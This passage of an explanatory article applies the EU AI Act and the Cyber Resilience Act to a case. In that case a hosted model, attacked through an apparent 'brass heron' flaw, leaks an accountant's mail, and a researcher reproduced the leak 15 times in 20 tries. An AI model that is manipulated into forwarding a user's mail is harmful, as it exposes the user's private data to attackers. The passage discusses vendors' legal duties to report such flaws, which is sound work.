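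Article 15 also doesn't apply yet. An amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the high-risk duties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in other products. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models depend on a model's capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, regardless of how customers use the models. The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

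The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, is more likely to matter to the accountant. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

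Whether this covers a hosted model depends on how the vendor sells it. A service that customers use only through a website is generally outside the Act. But the Act treats remote processing as part of a product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer is responsible for the remote software. If the accountant uses a phone app that sends her mail to the vendor's own model, the model is probably covered. This is less clear if the app relies on a model that another company built and runs.

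The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and it does not distinguish between code and weights. A vendor that files the brass heron report as a content issue could therefore still be legally required to report the flaw, but only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it. The researcher's 15 leaks in 20 tries show only that exploitation is possible, so her report should begin with the forwarded mail in the accountant's Sent folder.
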